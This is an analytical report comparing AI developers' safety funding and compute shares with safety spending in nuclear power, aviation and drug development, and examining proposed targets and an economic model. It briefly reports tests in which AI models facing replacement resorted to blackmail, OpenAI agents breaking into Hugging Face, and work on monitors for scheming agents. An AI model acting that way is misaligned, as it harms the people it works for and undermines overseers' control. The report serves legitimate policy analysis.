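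The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 and has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million in total. One recipient, Apollo Research, was building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The Forum doesn't publish how much of the fund came from the companies. If the four companies had given the first $10 million in equal shares and the philanthropists had given nothing, each company would have paid $2.5 million over more than two years.

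The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic as a backer without giving a sum, and reports that Amazon's cloud division offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Anthropic's support as compute. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million ($7.5 million) and Microsoft added an undisclosed amount, which brought the fund to over £27 million.

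OpenAI's contribution is about 21 percent of the £27 million. The Institute awarded that total to about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, so OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for that summer. But by August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

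Anthropic started its fellows programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and fellows now stay for four months. It offered each fellow starting in May or July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. At those rates, a four-month fellowship costs about $125,000 ($65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute), and 200 would cost about $25 million. This estimate excludes mentors' time and office space, and earlier cohorts may have had different terms. Some of the money may also have paid for research outside safety, because Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five tracks, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

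Google's giving is the hardest to trace, because even the Future of Life Institute's figure for Google DeepMind's research fund is second-hand.

| Programme | Announced | Awarded or paid | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Unknown | Not separated from Schmidt's |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Over $5 million paid to the latest 11 grantees | Not separated from philanthropists' |
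| Alignment Project | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Over £27 million awarded | £5.6 million from OpenAI, other sums undisclosed |
| Anthropic's fellows | No total | About $25 million, estimated from the terms | All of it |

### Credits and grants near safety

Some support comes as free use of a product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Such credits usually cost the giver less than their face value. If it cost the company 40 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing, a $50,000 grant would cost it $20,000. The credits are worth the full $50,000 to the researcher only if the project would have needed Tinker anyway.

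Other grants are related to safety research but not quite part of it. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A few months earlier, it had chosen 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for another set of grants. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* describes one of these, a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a system to share warnings of biological threats. But most of the 14 projects in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* concern economic policy, such as taxes and workers' benefits, so judging the whole set by the bioweapons headline would overestimate what OpenAI gives to safety.

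### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders

The largest promises come from outside the companies' budgets. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year, and $25 billion on health research and "AI resilience" in the years ahead. As of December 2025, it hadn't said how quickly it would grant the $25 billion, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

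In June 2026 the Foundation was still "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs this programme, doesn't say how much each area will get. If model safety got a quarter, it would receive about $32 million, more than four times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

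The OpenAI Foundation's first large grants had little to do with safety research. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in December 2025. The Foundation's payments should be easier to check than the company's, because American nonprofits list their grants in public tax returns. Kindora, a site for grant seekers, has copied entries from such returns that include the Center for AI Safety in both 2024 and 2025.

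Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity. These would be personal gifts, and the founders could choose causes other than AI. They may not be able to give much of the money until they can sell their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings.

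Gifts from a developer's founders or an affiliated foundation don't change how the company divides its own resources. If the OpenAI Foundation gave $100 million to university alignment researchers, the share of OpenAI's resources that goes to safety would stay the same. A grant from the company itself uses money its managers could have spent on the next model, while a founder who gives away shares gives up personal wealth. The field still gains from such gifts, but their value depends on how well the AI company does, so researchers who rely on them are not financially independent of the industry.

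### One year's grants beside research budgets

OpenAI's and Anthropic's grants are the best documented, so the next table adds them up for December 2025 to November 2026. The low estimate assumes 100 Anthropic fellows in those twelve months, and the high estimate assumes 150.

| Grant | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic's fellows | $12.5 million | $18.8 million |
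| Their part of the AI Safety Fund's $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| OpenAI's grant for research on children | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $20 million | $33 million |

The true total could be outside this range. The table leaves out gifts without a published value, such as Anthropic's compute for the Alignment Project, and it counts all the money OpenAI committed, some of which recipients may get later.

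Epoch AI's figures imply that the two companies together spent roughly $11.6 billion on research compute in 2025. The grants in the table equal 0.17 to 0.29 percent of that amount.

That comparison overstates the grants' share, because most of the grants are from 2026, when both companies spent far more. Their research compute would cost about $35 billion that year if OpenAI triples its compute spending, as it committed to do, Anthropic stays at the $6 billion a quarter it reportedly reached in the spring, and each still uses half for research. The grants would equal 0.06 to 0.1 percent of that total. Including researchers' salaries would lower the percentage further.

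The grants are also small compared with what the companies spend on their own safety work. Anthropic's fellows cost about as much in a year as the compute its safety research used in one week in July 2026.

Philanthropists and governments appear to give more than developers do. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned models, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is larger than the high estimate for both companies, though it may cover several years. Coefficient Giving was previously called Open Philanthropy. Under that name, it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, four times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project in 2026.

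The Alignment Project has about $29 million apart from OpenAI's contribution. Adding Redwood's grant brings the total to $41 million if the grant covers three years, at $12 million a year, or $65 million if it covers one. Governments and philanthropists supply somewhat less than this total, because part of the $29 million is from Microsoft and possibly other companies. But they also fund a great deal not counted here, including Coefficient Giving's other grants and the AI Security Institute's own research, for which it has recruited over 100 technical staff. The companies therefore probably supply well under half of the money for outside safety research.

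### Independence and influence

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a reasonable case for paying outside researchers. Developers are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, but they have no special advantage in many other kinds of research. Today's main alignment methods might also fail on more capable systems, and the field would then need ideas that don't depend on them. A company can't credibly be the only judge of its own models, so the AI Safety Fund has good reason to support independent evaluations.

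Developers have funded some research that produced unflattering results. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, in simulated workplaces. Models that faced replacement or a conflict with their goals sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Anthropic published these results, which suggests it wanted more than good publicity from the funding.

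The main worry is that the funder chooses the questions, and there is clear evidence that this happens. Fast Grants listed "weak-to-strong generalization" first among its topics, and the Superalignment team published its own experiments on it the same month. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund's early grants were only for research on models already in use, which excluded unreleased models. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who choose among them and help shape them.

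Research steered by a developer can still be useful. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and it became a key part of Anthropic's safeguards. But such work is closer to company research done by temporary staff than to independent research.

The fellowship is also a recruitment programme. More than 35 percent of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. Many others got help to do safety work elsewhere, so the field probably gained. But a fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to criticise it too harshly. Researchers who need special access to a company's models have a similar reason, because the company sets the terms. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, November 2026) reported that a pilot for outside evaluators looked much more restrictive than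 the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

None of this shows that company funding changes what researchers find. No study seems to have compared the results of company-funded AI safety research with those of other safety research. Such a study would have to allow for the possibility that companies choose researchers who already agree with them.

Some programmes separate the company from the research more than others do. OpenAI says its Alignment Project money doesn't influence which projects are chosen. This is plausible, because a government institute runs the selection and experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI joined. But the separation isn't complete, because the project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board. Under OpenAI's grant for research on children, the teams keep control of their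 conclusions and publish negative findings.

The AI Safety Fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies themselves set up, has managed the money since. By contrast, Redwood Research could rely on a philanthropist's grant to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although investigators still need a company's cooperation to see its internal records.

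## What nuclear power, aviation and drug makers spend on safety

People who think AI developers devote too little to safety often compare them with older industries whose products can kill. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and drug companies spend heavily on safety, but their accounts seldom show how much, because safety spending is mixed with other costs. The cost of a nuclear power station includes the reactor's containment, the thick building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, and the cost of developing a drug includes its trials. Estimating the share these industries spend on safety therefore requires deciding what to count, much as it does for AI developers with RLHF.

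### Nuclear plants

The best-documented safety costs in American nuclear construction come from retrofits, the changes owners made to their plants as the industry learned from experience. What Is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* reports that retrofits raised capital costs by about 28 percent on average. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island accounted for only 12 percent of that increase, though many people blame the accident for it.

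| Reason for the retrofit | Part of retrofit costs | Added to the original capital cost | Share of the final capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Other regulation | 50% | 14% | 11% |
| The owner's own decision | 38% | 11% | 8% |
| All retrofits | 100% | 28% | 22% |

The last column is lower because the final cost includes the retrofits (28 ÷ 128 is 22 percent). Neither column gives safety's exact share, because the figures include some retrofits that made plants run better rather than more safely, and they leave out the containment and emergency cooling in the original designs.

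It is also hard to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of bad management and design decisions, as the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, acknowledges. In the worst cases, new standards arrived during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But some rules had a good reason, such as a 1975 fire that burned a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

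*Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (Batkins, Rossetti and Goldbeck, 2017) estimates that regulation costs each operating nuclear plant $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year. It also reports $15.7 billion in regulatory liabilities across the industry, or $219 million per plant, mostly for long-term waste disposal.

American nuclear plants spent an average of $31.76 per megawatt-hour of electricity in 2023, including capital, fuel and operations, according to *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), a report by NEI, the industry's trade association. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $250 million. The annual costs of regulation would be 3 to 6 percent of that, or half that share at a plant with two such reactors. These shares are rough because the two sources are several years apart. They also measure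 compliance, which includes paperwork that may do little for safety and excludes precautions the owner would take without any rule.

### The claim of 20 to 30 percent

ptd's proposal that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety takes its percentage from nuclear power. ptd writes that nuclear plants often put 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs, as a lower bound, into "safety protocols and procedures", and picks the midpoint.

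The post links to two sources for this but doesn't quote a figure from either or explain which costs count as safety. One is a record in the US Department of Energy's archive of scientific reports. The other is a summary of reactor vendors' answers to a questionnaire, which SNETP, a European nuclear research network, lists on its website. ptd refers only to Hitachi's answer.

The questionnaire was part of a European project on small modular reactors, which builders would assemble largely from factory-made parts. According to slides from ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, the project aimed to develop a European supply chain, encourage common licensing and plan research. The summary comes from the project's supply-chain work. A vendor could give a well-informed estimate for its own design, but that wouldn't establish what nuclear plants "often" spend.

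ptd's wording has problems of its own. Protocols and procedures are mostly operating costs, whereas capital costs pay for things like concrete, pumps and pipes. And if 20 to 30 percent is a lower bound, its midpoint is not an estimate of what a typical plant spends.

The percentage is still plausible, because the choice of what to count can produce almost any number in that range. Suppose a plant costs $6 billion, including $1.5 billion for its containment and emergency equipment. Safety's share is then 25 percent. But the reactor would need a building anyway, and if an ordinary one would have cost $300 million, safety added only $1.2 billion, or 20 percent. Counting the full $1.5 billion plus $300 million for inspecting ordinary parts to nuclear standards gives 30 percent.

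Safety equipment also makes up a larger share of a nuclear plant's capital cost than of the total cost of its electricity. Nuclear Engineering International's *Cost shares of LCOE* breaks down the lifetime cost of electricity from two reactor designs, the ABWR and the AP1000. Construction, before interest, makes up 36 to 37 percent of that cost, and interest another 25 to 27 percent. If safety took a quarter of construction costs, it would make up about 9 percent of the cost of electricity, or about 16 percent with its share of the interest. These estimates are old and assume far cheaper construction than that of recent plants, but they illustrate how much the safety share depends on which total is used. A quarter of an AI developer's compute isn't directly comparable with either share, because compute is both the developer's main equipment and a large part of its running costs.

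### Aircraft

A regulator must certify that the design of a new type of aircraft is safe before an airline can fly it. *How it Works*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how the agency and the maker divide this work. The maker supplies engineering data and safety assessments and tests the aircraft extensively on the ground and in the air. The FAA checks the results, inspects the aircraft and authorises the official flight tests.

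The regulator's fee is the easiest cost to find but the least informative, because the maker's own tests and engineering cost much more. The European regulator charged €1.06 million ($1.48 million) for a business jet weighing 5.7 to 22 metric tons, plus €17,000 a year for a European design, according to AIN's *How Much for an Aircraft Type Certificate?* (2009). If the jet cost $500 million to develop (an invented figure), the fee would be 0.3 percent of the development cost.

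GAO's *Aircraft Certification*, a 1992 report by the US Congress's auditors, gives some certification costs. Boeing spent about $600,000 on an 11-hour flight test of its 747-400 for the European authorities, although the FAA had already conducted similar tests. Douglas said that differences between European and American certification of its MD-11 had cost it $21 million. GAO was studying duplication between regulators, so these figures cover extra work, not the full cost of certifying either aircraft.

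The Boeing test cost about $55,000 an hour. A magazine published by the engineering software company Siemens reports that flight tests for a later Boeing, the 787-10, took 900 hours across three aircraft, which would cost about $49 million at the 1992 price. The tests probably cost more than that because of inflation, and the figure excludes the ground tests and thousands of documents that certification also requires. The magazine also cites an estimate of $1 million to certify the simplest aircraft, with three seats or fewer, so a single percentage is unlikely to fit the whole industry.

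It is hard to calculate safety's share of development costs from any of these sums, because one test can serve several purposes. A test flight can measure fuel use, find a fault in the controls and satisfy the regulator. Virginia Tech's *Cost Considerations* (2024), a set of lecture slides on aircraft design, puts research, development and testing at about 20 percent of an aircraft's lifetime cost. That includes designing the aircraft, building 2 to 10 of them, and flying them. The 20 percent certainly covers more than safety, and there seems to be no official figure for the safety part alone.

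### Drugs

Drug companies have better data on what testing costs. The economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spent an average of $1.395 billion (in 2013 dollars) on research and development for each new drug that won approval. This includes money spent on drugs that failed but excludes the cost of tying up capital for years. Companies spent $965 million of it on trials in people. The companies supplied the data confidentially, and other researchers have found lower totals.

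Human trials usually have three phases. The first gives the drug to a small number of people, mainly to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. The second tests for signs that it works. The third is much larger and tests how well it works and whether it has less common side effects. A first-phase trial cost $25.3 million on average, and only about 12 percent of the drugs that entered human trials were eventually approved. Companies therefore paid for about 8.5 first-phase trials per approved drug, at a total cost of $214 million.

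| What counts as safety | Cost per approved drug | Out of what total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase trials | $214 million | $1.395 billion of research before approval | 15% |
| All human trials | $965 million | $1.395 billion of research before approval | 69% |
| Research after approval | $466 million | $1.861 billion of research before and after approval | 25% |

The 15 percent is too low an estimate of spending on safety, because later trials also test safety and companies test drugs on animals before giving them to people. But 69 percent is too high, because companies would need to test whether a drug works even if they knew it was harmless. The 25 percent is a poor measure of spending on safety monitoring, because research after approval includes trials of new uses and doses that could increase sales.

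### How much safety the rules require

Regulators in these industries seldom tell a company what fraction of its budget to spend on safety. They usually set a level of safety the product must reach, whatever that costs. They may also require a company to keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost too much for the good it does.

British nuclear regulation combines a fixed limit with a duty to reduce risk further. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* describes a basic safety level, usually a legal limit on radiation exposure, and a much lower objective that counts as "broadly acceptable". An operator that meets the legal limit must still make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

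The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires an operator to make a safety improvement unless the "sacrifice", meaning the money, time or trouble involved, is grossly disproportionate to the risk the improvement would remove. The ONR does not consider whether the company can afford the improvement, and it holds large and small companies to the same standard. A small operator may therefore have to spend a much larger share of its budget than a large one for the same protection.

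To compare cost with risk, a regulator must put a price on harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures harm in person-rem, the radiation dose in rem added up over everyone exposed. In 1995 it valued preventing one death at $3 million and estimated the risk of serious health effects at 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem. Multiplying the two gives $2,190 per person-rem, which the NRC rounded to $2,000.

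Suppose an upgrade would reduce the yearly chance of a severe accident at a plant from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that the accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem in total. The value of the upgrade is then

(2 ÷ 100,000) × 5,000,000 person-rem × $2,000 = $200,000 a year

Over 30 years that is $6 million, without discounting future benefits, so a $5 million upgrade would pass the test and a $10 million one would fail. The $2,000 covers only health effects, so a full analysis would add the cost of evacuating people and cleaning up land. The NRC has also raised the dollar values it uses since 1995. If it valued a life at $9 million and nothing else changed, the limit would triple to $18 million.

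A British-style test would require more spending, because an operator can refuse an upgrade only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the $10 million upgrade would be compulsory at the original $6 million valuation. British guidance leaves the multiple open to argument, and NERA Economic Consulting advised the ONR to refine it. The value of a life is also disputed. The UK's 2016 figure of £1.83 million came from an old survey of 167 people, and critics have argued that it should be about ten times as high.

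This calculation doesn't use the plant's safety budget. If the plant cost $6 billion, the $6 million limit would be 0.1 percent of its cost, and a cheaper plant with the same risk would have to spend a larger percentage. The safety share results from the rule, and a regulator might never learn what it was. NERA also advised the ONR to learn more about the costs its decisions impose.

In practice, a regulator may not follow the test closely. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, describes a British requirement for the vents of the ABWR. The vendor calculated that the requirement would avoid a yearly dose of about 0.1 microsieverts, roughly what a person gets from eating a banana. According to Devanney, the ONR didn't dispute this but insisted on the change, partly because other designs had already complied. At the NRC's 1995 value, sparing a million people that dose would be worth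 $20,000 a year. Devanney's account is one-sided, but a UK government study of small reactors, *Assessment of UK Regulatory Regime for SMRs*, took the general problem seriously. It advises vendors facing a costly design change to calculate whether the reduction in risk justifies it.

The United States is moving away from open-ended duties of this kind. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the NRC's chairman defends dropping the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". The chairman considers its replacement, graded dose thresholds, clearer and no less safe. Companies would know better when they had done enough, but they would have less reason to make cheap improvements once they were below a threshold.

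### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has almost the same accounting problem, because RLHF and dangerous-capability tests can serve both safety and the product. An accident could also harm the public far more than the company, which is a good reason not to let the company alone decide how much safety work to do.

The form of these industries' rules might also carry over to AI. The risk limits in the 2024 Seoul commitments resemble a required level of safety, but each AI company sets its own limits, while a reactor operator has to meet the government's.

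A test of proportionate cost is much harder to apply to AI because it depends on the probability of an accident. Nuclear engineers can estimate that from decades of operation and from the failure rates of pumps and valves, though their estimates for severe accidents are still uncertain. The worst AI accidents haven't happened, so no comparable record exists for them. Suppose a monitoring system would reduce the risk of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The system is worth $1 million a year if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000, and $100 million a year if it lowers it by 1 in 100. Informed people can easily disagree by that much, so a regulator and a developer could both apply the test honestly and reach opposite answers.

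AI developers also have no agreed set of tests that would show a model is safe, whereas an aircraft maker knows which tests it has to pass, and long experience connects passing them with flying safely. The difference is one of degree, since even nuclear standards keep changing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite how the United States licenses reactors. The retrofits of earlier decades showed how expensive it can be to build reactors before the standards are settled.

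Reactors and aircraft stay much the same for decades after approval, so their makers can spread the cost of testing over a long time. Newer aircraft are more complicated. According to Virginia Tech's slides, the Boeing 787 has 42 times as much software as the 757, which entered service in 1983. But once regulators have certified an aircraft, its maker can't change the software without showing that the change is safe. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and test results from the old model may not apply to the new one. Repeating the tests for each model would raise the share of its resources that goes to safety, even if each test were cheap.

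The largest difference from AI is that nuclear and aviation companies spend most of their safety budgets on protections that engineers already know how to build. AI developers know how to build some safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, but nobody yet knows how to align a very capable model reliably. Drug development is more like AI development, because a company that starts a trial doesn't know whether the drug is safe, but the trial follows an agreed method and the company can abandon the drug if it fails. An AI developer could spend the same share of its budget on safety as a nuclear plant by running more classifiers and still make no progress on alignment.

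## Proposed targets and economic models of the right share

Several people have proposed a share of their budgets that AI developers should spend on safety, and the best-known target is a third. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, has also called for a third.

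According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Bengio and his co-authors list an irreversible loss of human control among the extreme risks of AI and warn that safety research is lagging. That is a good reason for a large increase, but it would support a quarter or a half equally well, so the choice of one-third is a judgement. Because the target includes "ethical use", a company could also meet it partly with work on bias or privacy.

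### A quarter of compute at a score of 205

ptd's target of 25 percent of compute, by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, looks more exact. The 25 percent comes from the nuclear industry, and the 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd takes Chernobyl, with $700 billion of damage, as the worst nuclear accident. The most damaging AI attack so far is arguably the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.

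ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI models could complete. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the theft, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding these to 169 gives 203 to 208.

ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same method would give 238 to 248. ptd also calls the target "obviously, not enough", because one forecast puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. The argument for it is political: companies might accept it, and it would set a precedent for stricter limits.

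### Reserving compute and capping capabilities work

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes larger changes. In its example, companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities work. The minimum for customers lets companies keep earning money while their capabilities research slows. The minimum for safety reflects the view that some safety research, and some monitoring of models in use, needs a lot of compute.

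The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. It would rise to 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety research without much capabilities progress. All these percentages are examples, chosen by judgement.

Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group in November, propose a cap on capabilities research but no minimum for safety. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of all compute. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the shares for safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4 to 11 percent. All three grow about 2.7 times, so the example divides the freed compute among them in proportion to their original shares.

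Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Their estimate doesn't establish how much safety research is enough.

| Proposal | Safety's share | Out of what total | Basis for the number |
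|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third | Research and development budget | Judgement |
| ptd | 25% at a score of 205 | Compute | Rough calculation from nuclear costs and disaster damage |
| AI Futures Project | About 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | Judgement |
| Dean and Larsen | No minimum, 11% in their example | All compute | Result of an illustrative cap |

The size of a target depends on whether it is a share of research compute or of all compute. At the invented company, where research uses 45 percent of compute, a third of research compute would be 15 percent of all compute, while 25 percent of all compute would be more than half of research compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, safety would get 11 percent of all compute, or 37 percent of research compute, if all the non-capabilities research were safety research. Their cap could therefore lead a company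 to meet the one-third target, measured in compute, although it doesn't require any safety research.

### Gan's model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how a developer should divide its compute during a "takeoff period". This period runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The developer begins with 50 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. If it keeps these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months.

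The pace of capabilities progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capabilities research, so halving that compute cuts the pace to 71 percent of its previous level. More capable models also speed up the research, tenfold by the end of the period. Halving the share of compute that goes to capabilities research delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the developer's total compute keeps growing.

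Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. If safety has a share s of all compute, the speed of learning, compared with the speed at the starting 5 percent, is

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

The first half needs no compute of its own, because a developer learns some things by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, and quadrupling the share only doubles it.

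| Safety's share of all compute | Speed of learning | Months needed to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of this in any month is

(danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

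The first danger accumulates with time, because a model in use keeps having opportunities to do harm. The second depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long that takes. Slowing capabilities progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also prolongs the first danger. At full speed, the monthly risks add up to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

A regulator then tries to minimize that probability within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Customers may also lose only a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of the value they would get during the takeoff period at full speed.

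The second limit largely determines safety's share. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of customers' compute. Keeping 88.5 percent of the value therefore takes 78 percent of customers' compute (0.885²), which reduces their share of the developer's total from 45 percent to 35 percent. Capabilities research stays at 50 percent, leaving about 15 percent for safety.

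### The baseline results

Tripling safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent throughout the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent at the same cost to customers. In that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent by the time capabilities are halfway to the end point. Early safety compute costs customers less because the models are still weak and the chips few, and the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all the later danger.

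The next table shows what happens when customers give up more.

| Value that customers give up | Safety's share, if constant | Catastrophe, with a constant share | Catastrophe, with early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 15% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31% | 30% |

With a constant share, each of the first 10 percentage points of compute added to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.8 points, while each of the last 15 lowers it by about 0.65. The right share in the model therefore depends on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers, and the 11.5 percent is Gan's own choice.

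Gan also reports a case in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, and the early-spending plan lowers it to 14 percent. This result is less independent than it seems, because in both cases the plan removes about 49 percent of the total danger (the sum of the monthly dangers).

### Whether customers or capabilities research should pay

The extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance. In the main case, this reduces danger by 25 percent more per unit of compute than taking it from customers, which does not delay new models. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will release when the takeoff period ends.

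The harm from that second delay depends on what customers could do with the chips. In Gan's main case, the break-even point is 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers could use more than that after the takeoff period, taking the extra safety compute from them does less harm than taking it from capabilities research. If they could use less, capabilities research should give up some compute too.

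Gan's main assumption is that customers could use 95 percent of compute, so the additional compute for safety should come from their share. Under the alternative assumption, customers can't use more than their original 45 percent. The best constant plan then leaves their share unchanged and cuts capabilities research from 50 to 41 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 55 percent instead of 58.

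The break-even point rises as customers lose more service, because each remaining chip becomes more valuable to them. Once they have given up about 30 percent of the value, capabilities research should contribute even if customers could use all the released chips. The same is true at the 11.5 percent limit if capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of compute.

Gan applies this to Anthropic. The registration statement for Anthropic's stock-market listing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capabilities research could have received less than 64 percent.

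Valuing customer services differently can also reverse the answer. If their value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, capabilities research should give up the compute in every case. If it rises almost in proportion to compute, customers should give up the compute even when they can't use the released chips. Gan calls this valuation a choice, not an estimate.

### What the numbers assume

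The 75 percent and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that a system of strict risk assessments could reduce the 75 percent to around 40 percent. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The model therefore assumes that safety research works fairly well, so its results can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

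Another assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In one of Gan's tests, where the danger continues after takeoff, a constant plan within the 11.5 percent limit leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

The case for early spending also depends on Gan's baseline assumption that AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast by the end of the period but doesn't speed up safety research. The AI Futures Project instead expects time late in the takeoff to be the most valuable, because much smarter AI systems can then work on alignment. Gan calculates that compute for safety should grow relative to compute for customers only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. A tenfold gain, like the one assumed for capabilities, would pass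 that threshold but might still not be enough to justify the shift.

### Earlier models of growth and risk

Economists had studied a similar trade-off for whole societies before anyone applied it to one company's chips. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later counted alignment researchers at AI companies, modelled an economy that divides its scientists between raising consumption and improving safety. Its central equation is

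yearly risk of extinction = constant × (consumption)^a ÷ (safety)^b

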